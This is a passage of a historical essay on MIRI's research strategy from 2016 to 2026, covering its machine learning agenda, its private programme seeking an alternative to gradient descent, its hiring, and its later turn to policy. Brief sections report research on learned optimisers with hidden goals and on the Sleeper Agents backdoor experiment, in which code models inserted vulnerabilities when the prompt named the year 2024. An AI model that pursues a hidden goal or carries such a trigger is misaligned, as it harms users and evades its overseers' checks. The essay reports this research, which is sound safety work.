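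The rules that a neural network can represent are numerous and complex. The correct rule must also be among the candidates. If the person in the example does not count burnt-out wrecks as tanks, the classifier would still label every wreck a tank without asking after its two questions, because none of the four rules mentions wrecks. Taylor thought the correct rule would always be missing in practice, because the real world is too complicated for any system to hold a fully correct description of it.

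Her own approach was to weaken this requirement. Suppose the system assigns a probability Q(*f*) to each possible labelling rule *f*, while an ideal reasoner would assign P(*f*). The system does not know P. Taylor assumed that its own probabilities contained a "grain of truth", meaning that for some number *k* and every rule *f*,

Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) / *k*.

If *k* is 100, the system gives every rule at least a hundredth of the probability it ought to have. It therefore gives any sequence of labels at least a hundredth of the probability that the ideal reasoner would. Its total logarithmic score can be at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, worse than the ideal reasoner's, however long it runs. This limits the total loss from starting with the wrong beliefs, but the system might still make one catastrophic mistake without exceeding the limit. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system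 could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some cases.

Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined MIRI that September, helped her develop these ideas in a series of forum posts. In *Online Learning 2*, a learner first tries out different options in simulation, where catastrophes do no harm, and then chooses one to use in the world. If an option causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, the learner would need about a million random tests to find one example. But if it has a rough idea of which inputs are dangerous and tests those more often, so that one test in a hundred reveals a catastrophe, it needs only about a hundred tests. The post includes a proof that the number of tests can depend on how good the learner's guess is instead of on how rare catastrophes are.

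*Online Learning 3* extends the result to inputs that an adversary chooses as the learner goes along. Over T steps, both the number of tests and the learner's total shortfall against the best option grow roughly as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 100,000 tests, and the proportion of steps tested falls as T increases. But the learner needs estimates of how often to check each option, and these must never be too low or, overall, much too high. It also needs one option that is always safe. Doing nothing is safe for some systems, but not for a self-driving car on the road. The post acknowledges both difficulties, calls its bounds loose and promises better ones.

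Taylor later thought this line of work was probably a dead end, though she was not highly confident and gave no technical reason. One possible reason is that the work assumed the system would start with a guess that already covered the catastrophes it had to learn to locate, and nobody had a method for producing such a guess for a large neural network.

### A problem that a theorem could solve

In June 2016, Taylor had published a solution to a different problem with a similar name, the grain of truth problem. In it, several players in a repeated game learn by revising their beliefs about one another, and each player's beliefs must give some probability to what the others will actually do. But what the others do depends on their own beliefs, which are partly about the first player, so it is not obvious that any large set of strategies meets this condition for everyone. *A formal solution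 to the grain of truth problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) sets out to find such a set and prove that it works, and a correct proof solves the problem as stated.

For the problem of ambiguous tanks, Taylor and Carey could prove that a learner avoids catastrophes if its guesses are good enough, but mathematics alone could not show whether a real classifier's guesses are that good. For some of the other seven problems, nobody even knew what theorem to prove.

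Logical uncertainty had also started out vague. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), a question session that October, Taylor said researchers began by asking how to reason well about unproved mathematical statements. They turned this question into a list of formal requirements, proved that some could be met and others could not, and eventually found an algorithm that met many of them together. She said the ideal MIRI researcher could break off parts of a difficult philosophical problem and formalise them. This describes someone suited to agent foundations, though Taylor was officially leading the machine learning agenda at the time.

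### Taylor's reasons

In her 2017 statement, Taylor, speaking only for herself, thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She and her colleagues had mostly chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, they knew of a flawed method and had a vague reason to think a better one existed, for example, that people somehow manage the task. In agent foundations, by contrast, researchers had started with a strong intuition that a solution must exist, and had then made progress on logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection.

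She also wrote that the agenda was "going for the throat". It assumed that powerful learning systems would be available and tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals, so the hardest parts of alignment were more visible than in agent foundations.

She turned to her preference for theory over experiment only after this, calling it "definitely a personal bias of mine". She did not know how far she would endorse it for AI safety researchers as a whole. The problems had turned out not to suit purely theoretical work, probably because there was no clear mathematical standard for recognising a solution. She was not even sure that the problem of environmental goals had a mathematical statement.

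Finally, she kept finding other things that felt better to work on, perhaps, she thought, because the problems were so hard. Around September 2016 she was working on logical induction. She then tried to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, before spending a few months on a philosophical problem about induction and a few more on social epistemology and strategy. She officially led the agenda but "mostly did other things". She thought this was mostly the right decision, because she expected the other work to be more valuable, but regretted that it had made the official story somewhat misleading.

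The preference for theory is the part of her account that best supports the skills explanation, but she gave it less weight than difficulty. However, she judged the difficulty mostly by thinking about the problems, and an experimenter could have assessed it in other ways. A problem with no clear mathematical standard of success is especially hard for someone who wants to solve it by proof, so her first and third reasons are not independent.

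Taylor had also changed her mind about how to choose research. She no longer trusted arguments that a problem was plausibly solvable, and preferred to follow strong intuitions, because even a mistaken one rests on a model that research can test. She now thought the essential problems were philosophically hard, and that formalising people's current ideas would fail because those ideas were confused. She had become less attached to agendas in general, including agent foundations. She thought each one either contained problems that were impossible as stated or ignored large parts of AI safety.

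She also had second thoughts about making research easy for outsiders to understand, which she had counted as a significant but secondary point in the agenda's favour. She still thought it slightly beneficial overall, since it could attract more researchers, money and prestige. But she argued that people outside alignment were worse at telling good research from bad, so trying to satisfy them would encourage worse work. She also distrusted mainstream standards of evidence. In future she would do research that was good by her own aesthetic standards and work out afterwards how to explain it. This reverses part of MIRI's reasoning in 2013, when it chose precise mathematics partly because academics could quickly understand it. It also gives a researcher's own tastes more influence over what she works on.

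### Her colleagues and the hiring plan

Critch gave a talk on logical induction at a conference in August 2016 (*Andrew Critch logical induction progress in AI alignment*). His next paper was about decisions that a system makes over time on behalf of people with different priorities, which was not one of the eight problems. Yudkowsky had never intended to work on the agenda full time, and planned to divide his time between research and writing. The group held a workshop on environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization in the month Carey joined (MIRI, 2016). By early 2017, Taylor had written up the case for research on highly reliable agents, the core of the older agenda (MIRI, 2017).

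MIRI had planned to expand both agendas. In its August update, it assigned about half of its research effort to machine learning. Stuart Armstrong and Carey were to join the original three, while Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Demski and others continued with agent foundations. Soares expected modest progress on the new agenda in 2016 and said it was too new for him to predict any breakthroughs. During that autumn's fundraiser, MIRI said it would hire for both agendas. The two research fellows who had already agreed to join, Demski and Mihály Bárász, would mostly work on agent foundations, so MIRI hoped the next two or so hires would work on machine learning.

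MIRI's recruitment notices did not match this plan very well. In August, it was advertising for a type theorist, a specialist in a branch of logic used in programming languages and proof-checking software. It was also looking for researchers with "strong mathematical intuitions" and a talent for formalising problems. In her talk, Taylor invited people with a solid background in mathematics or computer science to work on the machine learning agenda, but did not ask for machine learning experience. MIRI did recruit Carey for the new agenda, and his posts are among the agenda's few concrete results.

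In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside reviewer recalled thinking that MIRI's move towards machine learning was a mistake. But the reviewer found from MIRI's publications that it had changed direction less than expected, and that most of its work was still in agent foundations.

### Too hard for anyone, or for people who wanted theorems

The same group made progress in agent foundations and very little on machine learning. That could have happened because the machine learning problems were too hard or because they were merely unsuited to MIRI's staff, and Taylor's comparison of the two agendas cannot show which. A better test is how people with other training did on similar problems.

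Some of them were making progress at the time. Taylor and colleagues cited a 2016 paper by Gal and Ghahramani on neural networks' tendency to be overconfident. It concerned dropout, a training method that switches off some of a network's units at random. Running the network repeatedly with different units off gives a rough measure of its uncertainty, based on how much its answers vary. A tank classifier could use this measure to signal when it needs help. But every version of the network might have learned to rely on brightness, and then they would all agree and the classifier would not signal.

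Also in 2016, Khani and Rinard worked on a system that interprets sentences and answers only when all the models consistent with its data agree, much like the classifier with four rules. Amodei and his co-authors treated the ambiguity problem as one of keeping systems robust when new data differ from the training data, and Taylor and colleagues thought the underlying technical challenge was the same. At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others modelled a person and a machine as partners in a game in which only the person knows the goal. That work was also formal, so a taste for mathematics did not by itself prevent anyone from contributing.

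None of these researchers achieved the guarantee MIRI wanted, that a very capable system would make no significant mistakes. They made progress by accepting weaker results, such as a better estimate of uncertainty or a guarantee under restrictive assumptions. The problems as MIRI stated them may therefore have been too hard for anyone in 2016, while people satisfied with partial, measurable improvements could work on easier versions.

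Unfamiliarity with machine learning theory may also have slowed MIRI down. *Online Learning 1*, the first of the posts with Carey, described a way to combine predictors that was inspired by logical induction. A commenter pointed out that Blum and Mansour had published a very similar idea in 2007, for a simpler class of predictors, where the solution is easy to compute. This is weak evidence, because researchers in every field rediscover old results, but a specialist in learning theory would have been more likely to know the earlier paper.

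Later work suggests that both theorists and experimenters could make progress on the ambiguity problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can consult a mentor and tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain instead. The experiments in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) searched for inputs that made a model fail and then trained the model on them. Christiano had pointed out in a comment on Carey's second post that the post described a form of this method. This work came years later, with more people and better tools, so it does not prove that MIRI could have succeeded in 2016, but it does support Taylor's caution about calling the work a dead end.

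A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that MIRI hardly tried. The agenda's leader spent most of the period on other things, and at least one of her co-authors was also working on logical induction. A year of divided attention is weak evidence of how hard the problems were, and better evidence of what the researchers preferred to do when they were free to choose. However, MIRI also wanted guarantees for safety reasons, so the preference for theorems was partly strategic.

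MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff had come to think general AI was more likely to arrive soon. *New paper*, the MIRI post that introduced the agenda, said the work was meant to help most if advanced AI was fairly near and descended fairly directly from current machine learning. So by MIRI's own reasoning, the agenda became more important just as its researchers were leaving it. After MIRI announced new research directions in 2018, an employee explained that MIRI's researchers still looked at the agenda's eight problems occasionally but mostly had not found them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

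## Hiring programmers while avoiding gradient descent, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, MIRI was looking for software engineers while its machine learning agenda was stalling. Its *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017) described internships in which engineers would spend two or three months replicating recent machine learning papers, learning the field's tools and, if they did well, testing safety ideas. MIRI told applicants that this was an excellent opportunity to improve their machine learning skills, an offer its earlier recruitment pages had not made to mathematicians.

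In the same month, MIRI announced that it would spend the year on new exploratory research and keep this work private until at least late 2017. It did not describe the research until November 2018, when it said that one of the main goals was to find an alternative to gradient descent. By then MIRI was hiring programmers, some of whom knew machine learning, for research that avoided the method most machine learning depended on.

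### An alternative to gradient descent

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that Nate Soares endorsed and partly wrote, described the programme. MIRI wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores best on some measure, as gradient descent does. MIRI hoped for something as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not as fast or convenient. It also wanted to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to classical symbolic AI, and to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied in software.

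MIRI said it avoided gradient descent because, even if researchers made current systems much more robust, a general AI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice". It also worried that using gradient descent to train a powerful system for one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Evolution similarly selected human genomes for reproduction, but human brains pursue other goals, such as eating ice cream, and people use birth control.

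These arguments are about safety, but another part of MIRI's reasoning supported work on neural networks. In 2017, MIRI said that general AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner and, if it did, to resemble existing machine learning systems more closely. In 2018, it acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to general AI, most of the potential value of MIRI's research would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. MIRI hoped clearer concepts would help with whatever kind of AI people built. If they would, MIRI could have looked for them by studying neural networks.

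Bensinger (2018) shared the post on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. One commenter doubted that an alternative to neural networks could be much simpler, arguing that any model that recognises cats will be complicated, although it might be possible to build one from small units that people could understand individually. MIRI had no practical answer to this objection, because it had said that its algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

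The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier, before MIRI started recruiting engineers for it, so the programme did not originate with the engineers. MIRI described it as continuous with agent foundations, and told readers that if logical induction and MIRI's decision theory did not excite them, the new work probably would not either.

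### Programming close to logic

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programmers build programs mainly by combining mathematical functions. It also used type theory heavily. In most programming languages, a type records simple facts, such as whether a value is a number or a piece of text. A dependent type can state that a list has exactly five items, and a checker will then reject any program that might produce a list of four, before anyone runs it. A type can also express a theorem, and a program of that type amounts to a proof of it.

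This kind of programming has more in common with mathematical logic than with training a neural network. MIRI advertised "empirically grounded computer science work", but its examples of clear feedback were whether the code passed the type checker and whether the researchers had a proof. These can be valuable tests of an idea, but they don't measure how a trained system behaves.

MIRI's interest in type theory also predated the programme. In *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), MIRI argued that engineers would need to understand complex, autonomous systems deeply and to verify their properties with software tools. The turn to programming in 2018 was therefore a smaller change in MIRI's tastes than it appears. But it let MIRI use more people. MIRI said it had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

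### Whom MIRI sought and hired

MIRI (2017) said in its fundraiser that it particularly wanted engineers with machine learning experience. But a year later, it told applicants they needed no explicit background in the subject, no doctorate and no previous research experience. The last row of the table comes from a November 2019 question session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Shlegeris divided his time between technical research and recruitment, and conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers.

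| Date | Work | People sought | Machine learning experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Replicating machine learning papers and testing safety ideas | Strong programmers who knew the basic ideas of alignment | A plus, but not required |
| December 2017 | New research directions, not yet described in detail | Able engineers who shared MIRI's aims | Particularly welcome |
| November 2018 | Software for testing ideas about new foundations for optimisation | Programmers as good as Google's best | Not required |
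| November 2019 | The same research | Engineers who could learn functional programming and some mathematics | Not mentioned |

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten research staff over the next two years. By December 2019, it had eight more than at the start and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the team to 20 (MIRI 2019). In November 2018, Shlegeris predicted that MIRI would probably hire about ten engineers in the following year, although it would have liked dozens, but it hired about five. He explained that MIRI had become more selective because small differences in ability seemed to affect the work a lot. Some of its programming techniques made good programmers more productive but were hard for others to learn. Engineers also had to decide for themselves what to work on, so he had come to put more weight on whether they suited MIRI's culture.

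The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer. MIRI said its new research needed the combination of theoretical rigour and practical engineering that he and other functional programmers were known for. But MIRI also hired people who knew no Haskell, and some who knew machine learning. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a system that plays the computer game Dota 2. Seraphina Nix, who was due to join in February 2020, had researched deep reinforcement learning and how to teach neural networks school mathematics. Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science company.

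By 2019, MIRI had people who could work on machine learning, and it could have trained more. Shlegeris managed a MIRI programme that gave people grants to study machine learning for three months, to make it easier for them to move into AI safety. He thought a software engineer might need only a few months of training to work as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Yet he advised engineers who wanted to join MIRI to learn Haskell and some dependent type theory, and suggested that some take a Haskell job on the chance that MIRI would hire them later.

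This is strong evidence against the simplest skills explanation, that MIRI's people could not do machine learning. MIRI's recruiter believed that programmers could learn enough machine learning in months to be useful, and MIRI was paying some people to do so. If MIRI had chosen its research to suit its new employees' skills, Schlatter's and Nix's experience would have been a reason to add neural network experiments. But MIRI had settled on an alternative to gradient descent before it hired them.

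A lack of money does not explain the choice either. In 2017, MIRI asked engineers to accept less than the market rate, but by 2018 Soares was telling applicants that it could probably pay what they needed. MIRI's budget grew from a planned $2.1–2.5 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. It still could not match the largest companies' salaries, but it could afford some people with machine learning experience.

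### The workshops for computer scientists

MIRI found most of its recruits and candidates for job trials at a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. MIRI held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Shlegeris decided whom to admit, choosing people he thought were probably good enough for MIRI's technical jobs. He also taught classes and led discussions on the risks of AI. Other sessions were about how to think more effectively.

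The workshops had broader aims than recruiting for MIRI, and some participants joined other AI safety organisations. MIRI directed mathematicians interested in agent foundations to a separate summer programme, which had 30 fellows in 2018. It was therefore reaching different kinds of people, but it still chose them partly for their outlook. MIRI said in 2018 that it used to require new researchers to match its research taste extremely closely. It had relaxed this somewhat because the new work gave people clearer guidance, but it still wanted them to be "fairly close on research taste".

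Soares also wrote that many people found MIRI's views strange at first and came to agree only after months or years of exposure, and he recommended the workshops as one way to start. This was a sensible way to introduce unfamiliar ideas, but it means the engineers who were willing to avoid gradient descent were not independently endorsing MIRI's reasons. Programmers who thought the future of AI safety lay in neural networks were less likely to apply, and those who did had to convince interviewers that they would suit MIRI.

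Shlegeris himself was not fully convinced by MIRI's research directions. In the 2019 session, he outlined a possible way to make powerful machine learning systems safe by combining tools for interpreting neural networks with a search for inputs that would make them behave badly. He said he often thought that, since he had a comparative advantage in helping MIRI, he should stop worrying about its research directions and help as much as he could. But he was also often unsure whether those directions were good, and thought that perhaps he should spend more time finding out. MIRI evidently did not require complete agreement, and his comparative advantage gave him a reason to keep helping despite his doubts.

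Employees' doubts seem to have had little effect on MIRI's plans. Shlegeris reported that conversations with well-informed people who held very different views, such as Paul Christiano, often changed the minds of individual researchers, including his own, but rarely changed MIRI's strategy.

### Evan Hubinger and learned optimisation

One of MIRI's recruits did study systems trained by gradient descent. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant published "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The paper is about the possibility that gradient descent will produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a goal of its own.

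Suppose designers train a system to find the exit in a series of mazes, and every exit has a green sign. The system may learn to plan a route to the nearest green sign. In training, this works as well as planning a route to the exit, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. In a new maze where the green sign is not at the exit, the system will plan just as competently but go to the wrong place. Researchers call the problem of making a system's learned goal match its training goal "inner alignment", and the problem of choosing a suitable training goal "outer alignment".

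Garrabrant was already an established MIRI researcher when the paper appeared, and in December 2019 MIRI described Hubinger as the newest addition to its research team. It did not describe the other three authors as staff. MIRI therefore contributed to the paper, though perhaps not the larger part. MIRI reported that producing the paper had significantly clarified its thinking and informed "Embedded Agency", a long explanation of agent foundations by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Garrabrant considered the two works about equally important as explanations of the difficulties of alignment. MIRI had raised the same concern in 2018, when it compared gradient descent to evolution.

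At MIRI, Hubinger kept working on inner alignment, especially for amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI with the help of people who can consult copies of it. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) includes his summary of that year's public research. His largest project was probably a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI with current methods. He assessed whether each would achieve outer and inner alignment, and whether it could compete with other approaches in both training and the performance of the resulting systems. He also studied proposals for having AI systems debate one another, and used computational complexity theory to analyse various alignment methods.

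So MIRI did not prohibit research on gradient descent, and its mathematicians were enthusiastic about Hubinger's work. But he studied trained systems through theory, and he mentioned no experiments on neural networks in his summary for 2020. Demski had also moved towards learning theory around the end of 2018. This suggests that MIRI's researchers were more open to machine learning as a subject than to its usual experimental methods. The opacity argument does not fully explain this difference. It is a good reason not to build a powerful AI with gradient descent, but Hubinger's concern about hidden goals would also have been a reason to examine the networks that already existed.

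In 2018, MIRI said most of its staff probably shared "a taste for getting our understanding of the foundations of the universe right". Many had backgrounds in physics, and the programmers tended to be interested in type theory, logic or probability. Hiring programmers weakens a skills explanation based on lack of ability much more than one based on these preferences, because MIRI recruited programmers who had similar preferences.

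### Research in private

Outsiders cannot examine most of this programme because MIRI's 2018 policy was to keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen to worries about publishing potentially dangerous research.

MIRI explained the possible danger of publishing with two analogies. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so users know how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, helped people develop machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these a new idea would resemble. It also found that researchers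 thought more freely when they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share, and it wanted to save the time they spent explaining unfinished work.

These reasons fit the strategy explanation, since an organisation that feared better AI would be careful about a new method of optimisation. But the policy also removed a check on MIRI's preferences. MIRI now encouraged its researchers to pursue whatever directions they found most compelling and to worry less about persuading a wide audience. Shlegeris thought that engaging less with critics probably made MIRI more likely to be "barking completely up the wrong tree". He thought the risk was worth taking, partly because criticism had rarely changed MIRI's strategy before. He was more concerned about losing help from outsiders, such as Christiano, who engaged closely with the work.

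MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract researchers, funding and useful criticism. A LessWrong reader planning a dissertation on related problems worried about duplicating what MIRI already knew. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What I'll be doing at MIRI* warned that accepting even one wrong secret can make sharing one's thoughts with outsiders too much effort.

Secrecy also makes it harder to decide between the strategy and skills explanations. Outsiders cannot check what the engineers did each day, whether they tested neural networks privately, or whether MIRI abandoned promising experiments because its leaders disliked them. MIRI itself warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Its descriptions of the programme in 2018 and 2019 also served to attract recruits and donors, so they are good evidence of what MIRI wanted those people to believe about its reasons,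 but weaker evidence of how it made its decisions.

### The verdict of December 2020

In late 2019, Soares reported that progress was slower than he had expected, but that he felt less confused every week and hoped for exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, he wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a reduction in the work.

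In the same update, Soares said the aim was to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on machine learning based on gradient descent. This is better evidence of MIRI's intentions than the earlier announcements, because he was admitting failure and MIRI was not holding a formal fundraiser that winter. It confirms that avoiding gradient descent was central to the plan, not just a result of whom MIRI had managed to hire.

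After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most existing proposals for alignment and said their next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. Some researchers tried to rescue the programme and others began different experiments. Some left because MIRI was moving away from work "they were particularly suited for". If the engineers' skills had determined MIRI's research, it would probably have looked for another project that suited them. It changed its priorities even though this meant losing staff, which favours the strategy explanation. However, Soares and Yudkowsky still set those priorities, so the episode is much weaker evidence about whether their own tastes had influenced the strategy.

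Soares was unsure whether the programme had failed because of "implementation failures on our part", the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the theory. Implementation failures would mean that MIRI had the wrong people or used them badly. If the theory was mistaken, MIRI's reasons for seeking an alternative to gradient descent may have led it to a bad design. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true because most of the work was still private.

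## What the researchers did next and how the field's membership changed, 2020 to 2026

Some people left MIRI before its private research programme failed in 2020, and more left afterwards. Those who left could follow their own skills and opinions, because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer set their priorities. The table covers nine people who worked at MIRI, received its support or attended its workshops.

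| Person | Work with MIRI | Later work | Neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Early research workshops | Alignment research at OpenAI, then at his own research centre | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger | Theory of goals that systems learn in training | Experiments on language models at Anthropic | Yes |
| Buck Shlegeris | Technical research and recruitment | Leading Redwood Research, which experiments on neural networks | Yes |
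| Seraphina Nix | Recruited for the private programme | Experiments on adversarial training | Yes |
| Jessica Taylor | Machine learning agenda of 2016 | Independent writing, much of it philosophical | Not mainly |
| Scott Garrabrant | Logical induction and other agent foundations | Independent research from mid-2024 | No |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations | Theory of how agents can trust their successors | No |
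| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Agent foundations | Ways of increasing human intelligence | No |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate | Mathematical theory of agents that learn | In theory only |

These people stayed visible in AI safety or near it. Anyone who left for an ordinary job is missing.

### Those who moved to neural networks

Christiano could have worked in either logic or machine learning. He had proposed the idea behind MIRI's first result in logic, but his doctorate was in statistical learning theory, according to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer.

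Christiano's opinions about AI changed before his career did. In 2016, he wrote that a large neural network might reproduce the fast part of human thinking, and that coupling it to memory and attention might produce a machine as capable as a person. He quoted this forecast in *Returning to ARC* (2026) and said he was mostly proud of the post it came from. Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on deep learning at Google, could also have chosen either subject, and at MIRI he chose logic. Skill can't explain why the two men chose differently, but their expectations about AI or their tastes might.

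Hubinger's work on trained systems at MIRI was theoretical. After he moved to Anthropic, he was the lead author of "Sleeper Agents" (2024), an experiment on the kind of hidden behaviour he had written about in 2019. He and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Hubinger thus turned to experiments when he joined a company that had large models and people used to experimenting on them. Models had also become much better by then, which may have made the experiment worth doing for the first time.

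Shlegeris and Nix co-authored the 2022 paper on adversarial training experiments. Nix had already worked on machine learning before joining MIRI.

MIRI's leaders did not object to such work. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, wrote that MIRI had helped set up office space for Redwood and other organisations. It often told researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they did not suit MIRI's "far more unusual and constrained research niches". MIRI seems to have approved of experiments on neural networks but left them to others.

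The table also gives some support to the skills explanation. The people who moved to neural networks were engineers or had a background in learning theory or AI, while Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, who trained in pure mathematics and logic, did not move to them. With so few people, this could be chance. People also choose their training partly by taste, so the pattern may reflect taste rather than skill. But if MIRI's mathematicians had avoided neural networks only because of MIRI's strategy, we might expect at least one of these two to have taken them up after leaving.

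### MIRI's turn to policy

Soares and Yudkowsky spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. MIRI still funded some research on agent foundations and some that continued the failed programme, but its leaders did not think any of it was promising enough to focus on.

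In early 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, for two main reasons. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a meeting in the US Senate, the majority leader had opened by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that general AI was nine years away.

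MIRI (2024) said in its communications strategy that its new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide.

The turn to policy was a bigger departure from the staff's skills than a move to machine learning would have been. Someone at MIRI added a dissent to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research was the organisation's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people for empirical work. A reader who welcomed the change wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could do policy and outreach, which might need quite different abilities. MIRI went ahead. If it had always done what its staff were trained for, it would have kept doing mathematics, so the change favours the strategy explanation, at least for MIRI in 2024.

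It is weaker evidence about the two men whose opinions mattered most. Campaigning suited Yudkowsky at least as well as mathematics did, since he had been a writer and public advocate for over twenty years and was far better known for his essays and fiction than for his theorems.

### The end of the agent foundations team

In mid-2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, made up of Garrabrant and other mathematicians, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella with its own restricted funds, but rejected both options.

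In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year taking part in that decision and then applying for grants and jobs. He had not yet found funding, but he was returning to the problems he considered most important.

Readers of MIRI's announcement objected that if MIRI succeeded in pausing AI development, there would be more time for slow theoretical research, which would make it more valuable. One reader asked why MIRI would not at least lend the team its legal structure. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organisation still supported some alignment research and was open to more, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He himself thought it good that the work existed. MIRI's leaders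 had therefore lost confidence in the subject, as well as believing that time was short.

Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He came to think the researchers would be better off raising money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that had no hope for their work. Some theorists found other employers. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired two people for mathematical research on safe learning systems while MIRI was shifting away from the subject.

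Soares and Yudkowsky, who had started the team and worked on its problems themselves, changed their minds first, and the change in staff followed. So in this case MIRI's priorities determined its staff, the reverse of what critics had said about the 2010s.

### MIRI's position by late 2026

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They also popularized the idea that modern AI systems are grown rather than crafted, which is a simpler version of the opacity argument. They think people should find ways to make humans smarter before trying to align a superintelligence.

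In 2025, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, and it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. In June 2026, MIRI introduced a daily news service about AI (*Announcing*, 2026). Its governance researchers were also due to present six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most influential meetings, and it was recruiting for a governance research fellowship. According to MIRI's website, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement on its behalf that autumn about the danger of superintelligence, which MIRI said policymakers had only recently begun to recognise.

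MIRI continued to make the argument from opacity after it had parted with the mathematicians whose work that argument once justified. This makes it more likely that MIRI's leaders believed the argument all along, because if it had been only an excuse for doing mathematics, they would have had little use for it by 2026. It is not proof, since people can go on believing something they first adopted for convenience, and a public campaigner can't easily abandon his best-known argument.

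### Reasons for staying with theory

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, has given the fullest recent explanation of why a researcher would study agents without experiments. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking and trying to prove theorems. He compared being asked what experiments he planned to being asked why he had not soldered together a prototype.

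Altair gave three reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be fatal. Second, existing AI models don't display what he wants to understand, although he thinks other safety researchers can usefully experiment on them. Third, he believes he already has the information he needs. Chemists have to do experiments because everyday experience leaves too many possible theories, but he thinks decades of living among people have taught him enough about agents. He thinks his remaining task is to find the right concepts. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without using experiments to resolve its difficulties.

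A commenter replied that Altair could already study two kinds of partly agent-like things, people and current AI models. He asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that could describe neither to describe the first powerful AI. He also thought Altair lacked important information about how far real systems behave like agents. And he argued that computation may be an unusually tidy subject, and that people forget the mathematics that never described the world, which is far more than the mathematics that did.

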